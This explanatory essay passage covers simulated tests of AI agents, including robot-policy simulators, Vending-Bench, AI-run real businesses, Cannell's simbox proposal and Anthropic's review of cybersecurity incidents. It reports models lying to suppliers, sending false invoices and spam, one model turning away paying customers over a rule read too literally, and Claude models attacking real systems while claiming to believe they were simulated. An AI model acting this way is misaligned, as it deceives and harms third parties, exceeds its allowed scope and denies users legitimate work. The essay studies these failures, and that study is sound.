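ranking error = average over models i of the largest |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

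Here R is a model's real score, and j runs over the models that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to model i. A model that the simulator ranks correctly against all the others counts as zero. The result was 0.0166, so if the scores are success rates, the simulator mostly misranked models whose real scores were less than two percentage points apart.

Comparing the actions a model would choose with those in recorded data takes less computation than running it in the simulation, but this test did not reflect the real differences between the three models. Letting a model act in the simulation, where its actions affect what happens next, therefore provides information that the comparison does not.

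These are the company's own figures, for its own robots, after a year of work on the simulator. Its engineers run the simulator and a real robot side by side from the same starting position, and can feed the policy images or joint readings from either one. By swapping one input at a time, they can tell whether an error comes from the images, the physics or the controller. World Labs likewise says its simulated tests predict which policies do better on real robots and where they fail.

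Simulated runs can still fail to show that a change matters, as with the extra image in *SimRetract*, so a developer who changes a policy's inputs should also test the policy on hardware.

### A simulated year of shopkeeping

Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses to see how they behave, built a much longer test called *Vending-Bench 2*. It gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for one simulated year. The model looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The model must pay a $2 daily fee for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end.

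A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. The test compresses a year mainly by skipping the hours when the model has nothing to decide. According to Andon Labs, a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens during a run. At 100 tokens a second, 60 million tokens would take about a week, so the simulated year would pass roughly 50 times faster than a real one. A faster simulator wouldn't shorten that week, because the model would spend all of it writing.

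In September results reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, and xAI's Grok 4.7 made $10,537. Grok 4.3, an earlier model, had ended the year with $35. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the models still have plenty of room to improve. One simulated year costs $104 in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra.

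### Simulated shops and real ones

In December 2026, the same company tested similar models with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a web host and 77 hours. All 15 lost money, and together they made 12 sales. Two of the models belong to families that had also taken the simulated test, though in earlier versions:

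| Model family | Final balance after a simulated year | Average result of a real business | Real sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | $15,515 (GPT-6) | −$89 (GPT-6.2) | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable | $5,422 (Fable 5.1) | −$203 (Fable 5.2) | 11 |

Astra came out ahead in both tests. In the simulation it made the most money by trading, but in the real test it lost the least because it spent little and sold nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivering within 24 hours too literally. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Andon Labs' comment that Astra's decision to do almost nothing came more from pessimism than from data. Fable spent more on advertising and made nearly all the sales.

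The tasks also differ too much for a fair comparison. Three days is a short time for a new business to turn a profit. The simulated vending machine has customers from the start, but the real businesses had to find theirs. All 12 sales came through Google adverts, and Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's adverts led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

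Real shops match the vending task more closely. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a version of Claude. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable in its second phase, with newer models and better tools. Newer models have mostly earned more in Vending-Bench too, so results improved in both the shop and the simulation. But Anthropic changed the shop's tools along with the models, so we can't tell how much of the shop's improvement the simulation would have predicted.

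Results elsewhere are mixed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports favourably on Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a report that another of the company's shops had no customers and was losing money fast.

Andon Labs also used its experience running real vending machines to improve the simulation, adding the cheating suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder Petersson (2026) describes turning records from its cafés and shops into repeatable tests, much as *TwinLab-Bench* does with laboratory records.

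### Honesty when lying pays

Vending-Bench also records how a model makes its money. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers.

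Models have behaved similarly with real money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, though the researchers cancelled them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Models can therefore be dishonest outside simulations too, but this test and Vending-Bench used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether a model that lies in Vending-Bench is especially likely to lie elsewhere.

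### Raising agents in closed worlds

In his 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jacob Cannell proposes raising agents in closed simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes, to study the broader question of whether an agent as capable as a person would care about others. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones might look like Minecraft or a detailed fantasy world. The agents would learn only from what happens in their world, which would have magic in place of technology, and they would not know that computers exist.

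Human judges would watch how the agents treat one another and could read their thoughts. The agents would never see their scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. In the hardest test, one agent wins power over its world. It can give up its own life to bring all the others back to life, or keep its power and leave them dead. Developers would repeat such tests with many designs and train only the most altruistic one on real-world knowledge.

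Cannell does not expect an agent of this kind to think much faster than a person. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing them at roughly one bit each takes about 10 terabytes, and the computer has to read through that memory for every step of thought. A GPU in 2022 could read about one terabyte a second, so with 1,000 GPUs:

10 terabytes ÷ (1,000 × 1 terabyte a second) = 0.01 seconds per step

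That is 100 steps a second, about the maximum firing rate Cannell assumes for nerve cells, so the agent would run at about human speed. But a GPU can do about a thousand calculations in the time it takes to read one byte, so each pass through the memory can serve many agents at once. Cannell estimates that such a cluster could run 100 to 1,000 agents in parallel, provided they share most of their skills and memories.

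The time saved therefore comes from running many lives in parallel. Cannell expects an agent to need about 20 years of experience, which 100 parallel lives could supply in about ten weeks, but as with other parallel training, no single life would last longer than that. Developers who wanted to see whether an agent stays kind through 20 years in power would have to wait 20 years, unless the simulation could skip long stretches as Vending-Bench does.

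The estimate is also based on 2022 hardware and a brain-sized agent. Cannell doubted that transformers in their current form would ever reach human-level ability. If they do, the balance between memory and speed could be quite different.

### The cost of a history and the limits of a village

One objection is that a closed world has no internet. Language models learn quickly because people have written down so much, but an agent in a simbox can't read most of it without finding out about computers and AI. A critic of the essay argued that developers would have to recreate the process that produced all that knowledge, which would be closer to simulating a civilisation than a single agent. They would also need to simulate many histories to test designs under different conditions.

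Cannell replied that the agent's own life is its training data. Writers could supply books, a history and a system of magic, as they do for games, and filter out modern ideas. He added that developers have to do many training runs to find a good design anyway. They could do all of those in closed worlds and then one more on real-world data, so the extra cost is a single run, which he put at under $10 million.

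The reply works only if the agent learns about as efficiently as a person. Today's language models need far more text than a person does, so a few shelves of invented books would not be enough for them.

Another objection is that a simple world can hide how an agent would behave in ours. A village might expose an agent that cares about nobody, but it can't show how an agent treats foreigners or rival groups. An agent may also seem less ambitious in a world with few resources. Cannell agreed that the test needs enough other agents and enough variety among them. He expects them to require little extra computation, since hundreds of agents can share one network and simple scripted characters can fill the rest of the world. The simulation would also compute in detail only what an agent is looking at, as video games do, so the world could seem as large as ours.

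Testing what happens when an agent makes itself more intelligent is harder. Cannell suggested using a magic potion to represent an upgrade. When the agent drinks it, the developers improve its network. But they can only install improvements they already know about. The critic worried about an agent that discovers better ones by itself, and the agent couldn't try this in a world without computers. Cannell thinks rapid self-improvement is unlikely, because he believes brains are already close to the best possible design.

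Another weakness is that the agent tested in the simbox is never the one people would use. The final agent would have the same design but would learn from the real world, including everything the simbox agents were not allowed to know. The test is informative only if altruism depends much more on an agent's design than on what it has learned.

### When an agent thinks it is in a simulation

Cannell keeps his agents unaware that they are being tested because believing that life is a test would make the results unreliable. An agent that expects a reward in an afterlife has a selfish reason to be kind, so the judges couldn't tell whether it cared about anyone. He also recommends designing worlds whose religions don't promise rewards for altruism. Today's language models have read a great deal about simulations and AI testing, so their developers can't rely on the models' ignorance.

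An agent can also use the same belief as an excuse for doing harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic first said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. The models had seen considerable evidence that the targets were real, and tended to interpret it in whatever way let them continue.

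To see how much the stated belief mattered, Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the situation was real made the model more willing to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns.

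Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. This result could come from a model that would never harm a real target, or from one that calls any target simulated when that suits its task. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the figures to the real world, and says that building tests that represent how an AI system behaves in actual use is an open research problem.
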